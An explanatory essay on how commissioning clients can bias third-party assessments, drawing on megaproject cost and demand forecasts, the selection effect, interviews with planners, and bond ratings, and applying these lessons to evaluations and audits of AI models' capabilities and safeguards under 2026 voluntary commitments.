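# How commissioning clients can bend third-party AI risk and capability assessments

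## Who commissions an assessment, and which answer each client wants

A third-party assessment is an estimate, test or check of an organisation's plans, products or conduct by someone outside it. Governments and banks commission these assessments before they put money into a railway, tunnel or toll road. Developers of advanced AI models now commission them too, to learn what a model can do, whether it could help someone cause serious harm, and whether its safeguards work.

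An assessment involves a client, who commissions the work and usually pays for it; an assessor, who does it; and users, who read the result and act on it. The users may be ministers, lenders, investors, customers, regulators or the public. They can seldom repeat the work themselves, so they depend on the assessor's judgement. The client often has the most at stake in the answer. A company that wants to build a toll road, for example, needs a traffic forecast before any bank will lend. The banks want to know how many cars will come, but the company wants the loan, and it chooses the forecaster, agrees the fee, supplies many of the assumptions and reads the draft. Each of those steps gives it some influence over the forecast, even if it never asks anyone to lie. For decades, researchers have compared forecasts for megaprojects (very large construction projects) with the results, and cost estimates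 have often proved far too low.

The same relation holds in AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, imagines a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls. The firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Customers might read the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even though every sentence in it could be accurate. If the firm also helped to design the controls, it has assessed its own work. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the example does not depend on his commercial interest.

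Secrecy makes it harder for users to judge an assessment. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood, uses the term "evidence-laundering" (without meaning it as an insult) for an assessment whose conclusion rests on facts that the report leaves out. For example, an assessor might see a developer's confidential security records and publish only the verdict that security is adequate. The advantage is that a developer will show an assessor things it would never show a competitor, but readers have to trust the assessor's reasoning as well as the assessor's honesty. Readers can accept a reported fact, such as a test score, if they believe the assessor didn't make it up, but they cannot see whether the client influenced a judgement based on hidden evidence.

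### Evaluations and audits

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Suppose an assessor gives a model fifty "capture the flag" exercises, computer-security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system and retrieves hidden text. If the model solves 31, someone then has to decide what that result implies about real attacks.

An AI audit checks a developer's claims, practices or compliance against a stated standard. Suppose a developer says that its monitoring software flags every request for help with chemical weapons and that a staff member reads each flagged request within a day. An auditor samples the logs, looks for requests the software missed, and checks how soon staff opened the flagged ones. The auditor then reports whether the developer does what it says.

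A client can influence evaluations and audits in different ways. The outcome of an evaluation depends on which exercises the assessor uses and on elicitation, the effort (prompts, tools, computing time, extra training) put into getting the model to show its full ability. The outcome of an audit depends more on the standard the auditor applies and on which parts of the company the auditor may look at.

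Buck also distinguishes between producing facts and analysing evidence that others have produced. Dangerous-capability tests by METR, a non-profit evaluation group, and by the UK government's AI Security Institute produce facts. METR was doing analysis when it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. Buck thinks the two jobs call for different skills and sees no strong reason for one organisation to do both. Buck expects that outsiders should generate only a small share of the facts that matter to a risk analysis, with the company reporting the rest. If that is right, most of the evidence in an outside review will come from the company under review, and even a careful reviewer can reach a wrong answer if that evidence is selective.

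### Which way each client gains

It helps to ask of any commissioned number which direction would please the client.

| Client | What the assessor measures | Answer that helps the client | What the client gets from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project sponsor | Construction cost | Low | Approval and funding |
| Project sponsor | Future demand | High | Approval and loans |
| AI developer, facing buyers and investors | General capability | High | Sales and a higher valuation |
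| AI developer, deciding on a release | Dangerous capability | Low | An earlier release with fewer restrictions |
| Rival developer or rival government | Risk from the competitor's model | High | Customers, or a case for restrictions |
| Campaign group, or a funder worried about AI | Risk from AI in general | High | Attention and support for its cause |

The sponsor's wishes for a cheap project and many users are compatible, but an AI developer's wishes conflict. A model that quickly finds flaws in software is worth more to a company defending its systems and is also more useful to someone attacking them. The same skill therefore appears as a strength in the sales material and as a hazard in the safety assessment. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic used the prospectus for its share sale both to promote its commercial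 promise and to warn investors that its models' "autonomous capabilities could increase the potential for harm". The developer gains most when the tests that buyers see reveal everything the model can do and the tests that govern release reveal less.

Small differences in test scores can matter a great deal for release. Many developers have adopted written safety policies with capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes how these policies work in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The company first tests whether a model crosses a threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the company has to add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company whose model scores just below the threshold avoids that work, so the Forum considers results near a threshold the most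 important for an outsider to repeat.

Some assessors of AI companies don't work for the companies they assess. Buck lists an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. A government can benefit when a foreign competitor looks bad, and a campaign group can benefit when the industry gets bad marks. These incentives are not evidence that either result was wrong, but readers can use them to decide which assumptions to check first.

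Assessors who work for nobody in the industry avoid one source of distortion, but they have much more trouble getting access. When a company doesn't cooperate, they also have to decide how to treat missing information. If they make their best guess, a company with something to hide does better by disclosing nothing. If they assume the worst, they may lose credibility with people who know more. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI developers on safety, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it, and that some people at Google DeepMind then found the scores less credible.

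Some clients also have reasons to want accurate assessments. A bank that commissions a traffic forecast for its own use loses money if the forecast is wrong. Lawsuits put some of the same pressure on AI developers, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to want honest warnings. OpenAI, for example, is defending a class action over a breach at Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. But this pressure may weaken as a release date approaches. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, and the testing went ahead without appropriate or enhanced security checks.

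### Three ways an estimate comes out too low

A client's interest in an answer does not show that the client bent it. Suppose a city's transport agency estimates that a tram line will cost £1.0 billion, and the city ends up paying £1.4 billion, or 40% more. That gap could have arisen in at least three different ways.

*Optimism bias* is a sincere tendency to expect lower costs and higher benefits than experience supports. The agency's engineers have a plan for each stage but none for a burst water main, so they expect every stage to go well and sincerely believe the £1.0 billion figure.

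*Strategic misrepresentation* is giving a deliberately false estimate to win approval or money. In one example, engineers calculated that a project would cost £1.4 billion. The agency knew the ministry would reject anything above £1.1 billion, so it cut the allowance for delays until the total fitted.

Because of a *selection effect*, the estimate that wins a competition on cost tends to be too low even when no estimator is biased. Suppose five cities propose tram lines that would each really cost £1.4 billion. Honest but imperfect estimators put the costs at £1.0, £1.2, £1.4, £1.6 and £1.8 billion, so their errors average zero. The ministry has money for one line and picks the one with the lowest estimate, which is also the largest underestimate. The line overruns by 40%. In general, if each estimate equals the true cost plus a random error that averages zero, the error in the *lowest* estimate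 will average less than zero. Real differences in cost between the proposals weaken the effect, but it persists as long as errors have some influence on which proposal wins.

One finished tram line isn't enough to tell these histories apart. If the ministry had built all five lines, the honest estimates and the bills would each have totalled £7.0 billion. If the engineers in every city had been as optimistic as in the first history, the estimates in that case would have totalled £5.0 billion and the bills £7.0 billion. But governments rarely build the proposals they turn down, so this comparison is usually unavailable. Distinguishing optimism from deceit takes a different kind of evidence, about what the estimators believed when they made their estimates.

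All three can occur in AI assessments. A safety team may sincerely overrate safeguards that it designed. A company may knowingly run a weak test. Selection can work through release decisions. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a test of dangerous skills, and several of its models would average 52% over many runs. Single runs vary by a few points because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, models do not behave identically each time. The models that happen to score 48% or 49% are released without the extra safeguards, and their published scores understate their ability. If the developer instead reran the test until a model scored 48% and reported only that run, it would be misrepresenting the model's ability.

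### How developers commission assessments in late 2026

In the United States, much third-party assessment is voluntary, and the developer decides how extensive it is. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies engage assessors when, and in as much depth as, they think will be most informative, for one of three purposes. An assessor may *confirm* the company's own work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods. It may test the *robustness* of a safety claim with its own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Or it may *supplement* the company's staff with expertise they lack. The phrase "a third party tested the model" could describe any of these, but they give users very different amounts of independent information. A reviewer who confirms results works within the company's framework and largely asks the same questions the company did, while a supplementary assessor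 is closer to a temporary employee.

The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, with more independent testing for models near one. This is sensible, given how few organisations can do this work. But it also means that the company's internal tests help determine how much outside checking takes place, even though those tests are what an outsider would want to check.

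Government review has also been voluntary so far. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House was drafting a framework for vetting the most capable models before release. Companies could choose whether to take part, and the White House had no plans to publish the terms. Under such a scheme, the government could be a more disinterested client than the developer, but outsiders would not know what it had tested for.

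The broadest commitment to outside assessment came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six companies signed an accord titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. As webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out, each company undertakes to put four layers of control in place:

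- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether they are "operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repair of any faults.

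The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe its four steps as voluntary, but the signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn them into law over time. Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcement.

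The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for the board committee to meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

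Desai points out that the accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. For example, a financial tie between company and auditor would not clearly break the accord. The clause on reports names only the board committee as their recipient, so customers and the public, whose confidence the accord is meant to earn, must rely on what the company chooses to release.

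The wording of the audit clause may matter more than any of these gaps. An auditor who asks whether controls are "operating as intended" measures them against the company's intentions, so a weak control can pass if it works as designed. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards have to exist, so an auditor who signs in December may agree to a scope and fee before anyone has settled what standards the company must meet.

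## How far megaproject estimates miss, and whether that shows deception

A commissioned estimate is easiest to judge when someone can later compare it with the outcome. Transport projects allow this because their final costs and passenger numbers eventually become known. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher at Aalborg University in Denmark and later at Oxford, has collected such comparisons for more than two decades, and his group's papers dominate research on the subject. They make two separate claims: that cost estimates for large projects are usually too low, often by a wide margin, and that the people behind those estimates are usually lying. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

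### Construction costs

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated with actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. The estimate is the construction budget when the decision to build was made, and the actual cost is the construction cost in the accounts at completion. Both are in fixed prices, so inflation doesn't count as an overrun. Where they had no estimate from the time of the decision, they used the nearest one available, usually a later one. Later estimates tend to be more accurate, so this probably makes the overruns look smaller than they were.

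The outturn exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects.

| Project type | Number of projects | Average cost overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

The overall average depends on the mix of project types. Roads make up about two-thirds of the sample and have the smallest overruns, so a sample with more railways would have given a figure well above 28%. The averages are also a poor guide to any single project, especially for bridges and tunnels, where the standard deviation is nearly twice the mean. Many of the projects are not megaprojects, as costs ranged from $1.5 million, for a stretch of road, to $8.5 billion.

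The projects opened between 1927 and 1998, so the researchers could check whether estimates had improved over time. They found no significant trend in the estimates' accuracy, either by year of decision (known for 111 projects, p = 0.22) or by year of completion (known for 246, p = 0.28). The usual threshold for significance is p < 0.05. This doesn't prove there was no trend, and 111 projects of different types is a small sample, but a large improvement should have been detectable.

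### Passengers and traffic

In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005) compared traffic forecasts from the time of the decision to build with actual traffic in the first year of operation, for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries.

Rail passenger forecasts were too high in more than nine cases out of ten, by 106% on average. At that rate, a line with a forecast of 206,000 passengers would carry 100,000. The average excludes two German lines that the researchers treated as statistical outliers; including them lowers it to 65%. First-year counts may also understate later ridership if people take a few years to change how they travel, but even a generous allowance for that leaves a large gap.

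Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but they were too low about as often as too high, and actual traffic averaged 9.5% above forecast. Neither road nor rail forecasts improved over the 30 years of the study. However, the researchers mentioned early results from a US government study of 19 newer rail projects, 68% of which fell more than 20% short of their forecasts, compared with 84% in their own sample. They couldn't tell whether the difference was due to chance.

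Later datasets are much larger. Flyvbjerg and the economist Dirk Bester published *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) on projects from 1927 to 2013. They found that, on average, costs ran over and benefits fell short in every category of project, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021), and the pattern had changed little over time. The data cover 104 countries and include dams, power plants and buildings as well as transport, as the construction magazine ENR reports in *Study: Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'*. Alexander Budzier, who works with Flyvbjerg at Oxford, now has a dataset of more than 22,000 projects in 126 countries, according to PMI (2026), the project managers' professional association. Datasets like these can make the size of the errors more certain, but they are harder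 to use as evidence of motive because finished projects include only proposals that somebody chose to build.

### From the pattern to the motive

The 2002 article argues for deception by elimination:

1. If estimators made honest mistakes, they would guess too high about as often as too low.
2. If they lacked experience or good methods, their mistakes would shrink as they learned.
3. In fact they guess too low 86% of the time, and they haven't improved.
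4. Sincere optimism doesn't explain this, because a whole profession would not go on fooling itself for 70 years.
5. Sponsors do gain from low estimates, which help them win approval and money, and they rarely suffer for them. Deliberate underestimation therefore fits the data best.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not call this final proof, which they said would require asking many forecasters and sponsors about their intentions. But they wrote in their abstract that underestimation "cannot be explained by error", and critics have mostly attacked that stronger claim.

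The group's own demand study contains a counterexample to the first two steps. Road traffic in Denmark fell after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, for the first time in decades, and Danish forecasters adjusted their models to what they took for a lasting trend. When traffic then boomed, their forecasts were far too low, and the average error grew from 3% to 55% within about ten years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute these one-sided, worsening errors to an outdated assumption. Deception is an unlikely explanation, because planners presumably had no reason to make their roads look less useful. A shared assumption in one country can't explain overruns in 20 countries over seven decades, but the Danish case shows that honest errors can run in one direction for years.

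Costs also have more room to rise than to fall. Bad ground can double the price of a tunnel, but good luck can't cut it to zero. An honest engineer who quotes the single most likely cost will therefore be too low on average. This explains little by itself, though. Suppose costs follow a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long right tail, and every engineer quotes its peak. For 86% of projects to exceed their estimates, the curve would have to be so lopsided that the average overrun was above 400%, far more than the actual average of 28%.

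The step about learning assumes that estimators find out how wrong they were, but many don't, or find out too late. The engineer who priced a tunnel may have changed jobs by the time it opens, and many cities build only one metro. Flyvbjerg no longer seems to rely on this step. In 2002 his group thought it implausible that forecasters would stay optimistic for 70 years. Two decades later he told ENR that a behavioural scientist would expect them to: "People had the same brains in 1927 as in 1960 and 2013." If optimism does not fade with experience, the lack of improvement is no evidence against optimism as the explanation, and step 4 fails.

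The best support for deception comes from comparing rail with road. Rail sponsors more often have to compete for money, while American states receive most of their highway funds by formula. Competing sponsors have more reason to slant their figures, and rail estimates are worse for both costs and demand. The researchers also collected explanations for the errors in 234 demand forecasts. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation for rail, but not a leading one for road. Some explanations came from project managers and others from other researchers, and the data don't separate the two, so part of the tally may be outsiders' opinion. The rail comparison also has a weakness, because competition for money produces overruns even when everybody is honest.

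### Overruns without any bias

In *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) use the selection effect, illustrated earlier with the five tram lines, to dispute the argument's first step. This working paper became the journal article *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*.

To see how large this effect is, suppose that five equally good projects would each actually cost 100. Each estimate equals 100 plus a normally distributed random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20. The ministry builds the project with the lowest estimate.

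The smallest of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages

5 ∫ z φ(z) [1 − Φ(z)]⁴ dz ≈ −1.163,

where φ is the density of the distribution and Φ the probability of drawing a value below z. One draw has to equal z, the other four have to exceed it, and any of the five can be the smallest. The expected value of the winning estimate is therefore

100 − 1.163 × 20 ≈ 77.

The project costs 100, so a typical overrun is about 30%. Overruns are also nearly universal, because the winner avoids one only if all five estimates are 100 or more, and the chance of that is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. With three candidates, the winning estimate averages 83 and the project overruns 87.5% of the time. That is close to the 86% in the 2002 data, even though no one in this example deliberately lowered an estimate.

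Equally good projects are an extreme case. If true costs also vary between projects, with a standard deviation of 20, the lowest of five estimates averages 67 and the project chosen costs about 84, an overrun of about 25%. The ministry has still done well, because the average candidate would have cost 100.

Eliasson and Fosgerau prove the general result. Let X be a project's real payoff and Y its predicted payoff, and suppose predictions are right on average across all candidates, so that E[Y − X] = 0. If a higher prediction makes a project more likely to go ahead, then E[Y − X | project built] > 0, meaning that built projects return less than predicted on average. The bias grows as the predicted payoff required for approval rises. It can arise without a formal competition, because even a city's only metro proposal has usually survived earlier rounds in which officials dropped ideas that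 looked too expensive.

Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail proposals from Swedish planning, treated the listed costs and benefits as true, and added random errors to simulate forecasts. They then selected the 100 proposals with the highest predicted ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% led to average cost overruns of about 15%, and errors of 50% led to overruns of about 30%. With errors of 40% and only one proposal in ten selected, costs overran by almost 40% and forecasts overstated benefits by almost 30%. Errors of this size are plausible, given that overruns in the 2002 sample have a standard deviation of 39 points. They conclude that overruns of the size researchers have observed don't prove intentional misrepresentation, though their simulation doesn't rule it out.

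Selection could account for much of the cost record, but it explains rail passenger forecasts less well. They overstated passenger numbers by 106%, or 65% if the German lines are included, compared with almost 30% for benefits in the simulation. Harsher selection or larger errors would narrow the gap, but this is where selection alone looks weakest. If officials had picked roads for their predicted traffic, actual traffic should have fallen short of the forecasts on average. It didn't, yet road costs overran by 20%. Perhaps officials chose roads on cost and paid little attention to traffic, or perhaps something besides selection pushed the cost estimates down. The traffic and cost figures come from different samples of roads, so the comparison is only suggestive.

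Selection also weakens the contrast between rail and road as evidence of lying, because fiercer competition should make the winning projects' estimates less accurate whether or not sponsors lie.

### The quarrel over sample, baseline and motive

Five years after Eliasson and Fosgerau's paper, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) again argued in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that honest errors would be random or close to random, but they did not address selection. They were answering a different and much angrier critique, *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, in which Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) called the conclusions of the 2002 article unfounded and objected to its sample, baseline and charge of lying.

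Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the sample unrepresentative, and calculated that it should have contained 383 projects. The reply on size is convincing. Once a population is much larger than the sample, its size hardly affects how many cases a researcher needs, which is why a pollster needs about as many respondents in Iceland as in the United States. Whether the sample is representative is harder to settle. Flyvbjerg's group had included every project with usable data, and had said in 2002 that such a sample was probably not representative. They thought it understated overruns, since managers of badly run projects have reason to withhold their records. As a check, they cited Swedish road projects from the national auditor, which had larger overruns than the roads in their sample. Their view is plausible, but one check on one type of project in one country can't settle it, and people may also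 document notorious projects more thoroughly than uneventful ones. High statistical significance doesn't help, because it rules out chance but not a skewed sample. Outsiders can't easily recheck the data either, since the sources, according to Flyvbjerg's group, often insist on non-disclosure agreements.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's second objection was that overruns should be measured from the budget at the signing of the construction contract, which comes later than the decision to build and usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract price is right for judging how well a builder kept to its bid, but judging whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost requires the budget at the decision to build. They also noted that an earlier study by Love, which used the contract baseline, had found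 overruns in 55 of 58 Australian projects.

The size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate it is measured from. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects through successive national investment plans. He is not a complete outsider, since he works partly for the Swedish Transport Administration, which draws up the proposals for those plans. Estimates rose by 28% on average between early and late planning, but final costs were only about 7% above the estimates at the go-ahead. Because the decision to build had usually been made long before the go-ahead, the 7% figure makes Swedish estimates look better than they were when it mattered. The government revises the plan every four years, and it typically drops fewer than a handful of projects, often none. Flyvbjerg's group also accepts that the real decision often comes before the formal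 one, and that overruns are larger when measured from it. To judge whether a sponsor misled a ministry, the relevant estimate is the one the ministry had while it could still reject the project.

Eliasson also found that most Swedish projects changed little in cost, while a minority became far more expensive. This is hard to reconcile with widespread, routine understatement of costs by sponsors. The large overruns could equally reflect serious misrepresentation in a few projects or severe, unexpected ground problems.

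Data sources and exclusions can change the results as much as the baseline does. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most projects came in close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reviewed the institute's data and found that 65% of the 51 projects it had researched by hand overran, by 52% on average. In a consultancy's database of 542 projects, the share was 34%, after the institute had removed 56 projects with very large overruns. The institute also lacked early figures for 68% of projects and assumed that these had no early overrun. Flyvbjerg's group is right that these choices would hide overruns, but it has its own professional stake in the argument because it prepares corrected forecasts for clients.

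Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui went furthest on motive, saying in a statement quoted in TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* that "no evidence at all" supports delusion and deception as the main explanations for low cost estimates. They attribute overruns mainly to complexity and to changes in a project's scope as it develops. Flyvbjerg's group replied that planners know from experience that scope grows, and still leave the growth out of their estimates. That seems a fair answer, but it doesn't explain why they leave it out. The group also had direct evidence from planners who admitted in interviews that they had produced figures they knew to be wrong. Those admissions show that deception happens, but interviews with some planners can't show how much of the 28% average comes from it, or whether it is a main cause.

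Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui complained that the choice between error and lying was a false one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had never denied that both could occur in the same project, but by this point their position had softened. The 2002 article had rejected optimism as a primary cause, whereas they now described the root cause as human bias, "psychological and political".

The exchange ended without agreement. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, argued that the case for the planning fallacy, a form of optimism bias, rested on "methodological artifacts". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking "Fake News" in the post-truth era*, replied that their critics had left 13 of 14 alleged statistical errors unanswered. They inferred that the critics had no answer, but silence doesn't show that, and few of the 14 alleged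 errors had any bearing on whether sponsors lie. A 2026 review, *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, still finds significant disagreement about root causes.

### What evidence of intent would look like

Different causes, only some of them dishonest, can produce the same overruns. If projects that truly cost 100 overrun by 28%, their estimates averaged 78. Sponsors might have cut honest estimates by 22%. Alternatively, ministries might have picked the cheapest-looking of three honest proposals for each project, which would lower the average estimate to 83, and sincere optimism might have lowered it by another 6%. Or ministries might have chosen the same way, but the last 6% was a deliberate understatement. A dataset of estimates and final costs would look the same in all three cases, however many projects it included.

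Eliasson and Fosgerau offer a test that uses only finished projects. If selection is at work and errors add to the true payoff, the projects with the worst real payoffs should show the largest forecasting errors. But sponsors of weak projects also have the most reason to exaggerate, so deception would produce much the same pattern.

Estimates for proposals that governments rejected would be more useful. If an independent team priced every proposal in a funding round before governments chose the winners, and the sponsors' figures were lower on average than the team's, the gap would have to come from optimism or deceit rather than selection. To tell those two apart, an investigator would need something like a higher internal figure that the sponsor chose not to publish, or testimony from the person the sponsor told to change it.

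## Choosing and paying the assessor

Martin Wachs, a transport researcher at the University of California, collected testimony of that kind in the 1980s by interviewing public officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects. He wrote about the interviews in *When Planners Lie with Numbers* (1989) and in a 1990 paper on ethics and advocacy in forecasting, and Flyvbjerg retells several of them in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). In one, a young planner in tears said she had estimated that a light-rail extension to a railway station might carry 2,000 to 3,000 passengers a day. An elected county supervisor told her to raise the estimate to between 12,000 and 15,000, which he thought the project needed to win a federal grant. When she refused, he asked her superior to take her off the project and have someone else "revise" the estimate.

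The supervisor first tried to change the number, then tried to replace the forecaster. Replacing the forecaster leaves less evidence. The new forecaster might sincerely prefer a travel model that gives a higher figure, and readers of the final forecast wouldn't learn that a colleague had arrived at about a fifth of it. A client that hires outside firms can avoid the confrontation too, by giving the next job to a different firm.

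### What forecasters said about their clients

Other people told Wachs that they had revised their forecasts many times because their superiors were unhappy with the results. One planner had reluctantly and repeatedly raised the passenger figures and cut the cost figures for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished line cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, the politician told the press that the staff seemed to have made a big mistake. A consultant said that forecasters who want to succeed in the business have to fit their results to the client's wishes.

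The politician was applying explicit pressure. The consultant's remark also covers assessors who work out what the client would like and supply it unasked. This can be harder to investigate than explicit pressure, because there may be no email, witness or earlier draft with a different number, and the client can truthfully say that it never asked for anything.

Wachs's interviews show that officials ordered false forecasts and how they did it, but don't support his conclusion that abuse of forecasting was "nearly universal". Flyvbjerg's account doesn't give the number of people Wachs interviewed, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk.

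*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg 2004), a British study, lists the 13 people interviewed for it about local transport schemes, mostly trams. Flyvbjerg wrote it with the consultancy COWI for the Department for Transport, so it was itself a commissioned assessment. Six of the interviewees worked for the department and four were consultants. Only one, the project director of Nottingham's tram, ran a local scheme, although the study's main findings are about how local authorities behave.

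Those authorities competed for national money and usually did not pay for overruns. No major approved scheme had ever lost its approval because of rising costs. The interviewees described approval as a test to pass, and several said that authorities "play the game" by keeping budgets low and stressing benefits. One planner said that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to tell politicians, who know that a high figure hurts the chance of funding. A project manager first said that people intentionally made projects look as good as possible, "and that is for sure". He then corrected himself, saying that nobody sat around a table planning how to get money out of the government, but that everyone knew about the competition and nobody had paid much attention to costs.

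Most of the interviewees blamed routine more than intent to cheat, though almost all agreed that some people had deliberately exploited the system. In 2004 Flyvbjerg called these findings preliminary and wrote that it would be unfair to accuse most local authorities of deliberate under-budgeting. He made a much stronger claim in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, writing that the British and American interviews together "falsify" the idea that honest error or optimism explains low estimates when political pressure is high. His cautious 2004 wording fits the evidence better, because thirteen interviews can't falsify that idea, especially when most of the interviewees said something milder.

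The interviewees disagreed most about consultants. Those who were not consultants praised the consultants' professional standards but thought they concentrated on justifying projects instead of scrutinising them. One project manager said that decent consultants would reject an obviously bad scheme, but that many had a financial reason to keep schemes in the "grey zone" going. The consultants answered that reputation was their main asset and that they used the same approach for every client. They accepted that their appraisals often focused on benefits, but said that clients had asked for this and that the Department had not required much analysis of risk until recently.

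That defence may be sincere, but a consultant can answer every question honestly and still produce a one-sided appraisal if the client only asks about benefits. Concern for reputation does not always favour accuracy either. Its effect depends on whose opinion brings in work, and the local authorities who hired these consultants wanted their schemes approved.

Anticipation can be unconscious. In Access Magazine's *No Lying Game*, Luci Yamamoto, a former editor of the magazine, argues that outright falsifiers are less common than people who believe so firmly in a project that they "subconsciously" produce figures that support it. Such people would be insulted to be called dishonest. Yamamoto offers this as opinion, without data, but it matches the project manager's second thoughts.

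American transit forecasting has probably improved since Wachs did his interviews. Voulgaris (2017), in a doctoral dissertation that Wachs helped to examine, found that forecasts had become more accurate and less biased over the long term. Over the same period, people in the field came to see forecasts less as a way to promote projects and more as a way to make competition for funds fair, and later to inform local decisions. Some of the improvement in cost estimates came from a move to smaller projects, which are easier to price. The rest is consistent with the idea that forecasts improve when less money depends on a favorable result.

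### Influence without a request

A client can get a biased assessment even if every assessor is honest. Suppose that a toll road will carry 20,000 cars a day and that its promoter can choose among five honest forecasters. They disagree about how drivers react to tolls, so their forecasts would be 16,000, 18,000, 20,000, 22,000 and 24,000. The promoter has read their earlier reports and hires the one whose forecasts tend to be highest. The bank then receives a forecast that is 20% too high from someone who sincerely believes it. This is the selection effect again, applied to assessors instead of projects.

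A promoter who chooses a forecaster by its past forecasts also has no unfavourable reports to hide, unlike one who commissions five forecasts and shows the bank only one. If other promoters choose in the same way, the two lowest forecasters will run short of work. They may leave the business or, without anyone telling them to, come to accept their competitors' assumptions. Clients can therefore affect strict assessors by not hiring them.

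Payment by result makes the incentive stronger, and a contract can have that effect without mentioning results. Flyvbjerg found that in Britain a consultancy typically followed a project through all its main stages. A firm might charge £300,000 for a forecast and expect a further £5 million in profit from design and supervision if the project goes ahead. A forecast that raised the chance of approval from 50% to 70% would then be worth an extra £1 million to the firm on average, more than three times the fee. In a later review of 25 years of research, quoted in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), Wachs wrote more generally that forecasting firms "stand to benefit if a decision is made to proceed with the project".

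Payment by result can also reward caution. Partnerships UK, which the British government created to speed up public-private partnerships, often earned a fee that depended on whether the project met its budget. An assessor on those terms has a reason to look for missing costs, but also a reason to recommend too large a budget, and project managers tend to spend whatever budget they have. To reward accuracy, the fee would have to fall for overestimates as well as underestimates, and the assessor would have to wait years for some of the money.

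### Who pays for a bond rating

None of this shows how much difference payment makes. Clients, projects and assessors all vary at once, so a flattering forecast might be due to a good project rather than to who paid for it. Credit ratings offer a cleaner comparison. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors once paid the agencies for these grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

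In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the four-year gap between Moody's and S&P's switches from charging investors to charging bond issuers. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors still paid S&P, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A change in the economy or in the quality of borrowers can't easily explain this, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings.

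The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full grade. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. Ratings rose only on bonds likely to bring in high fees, where the agency had more to gain from leniency, or on bonds of lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better grade.

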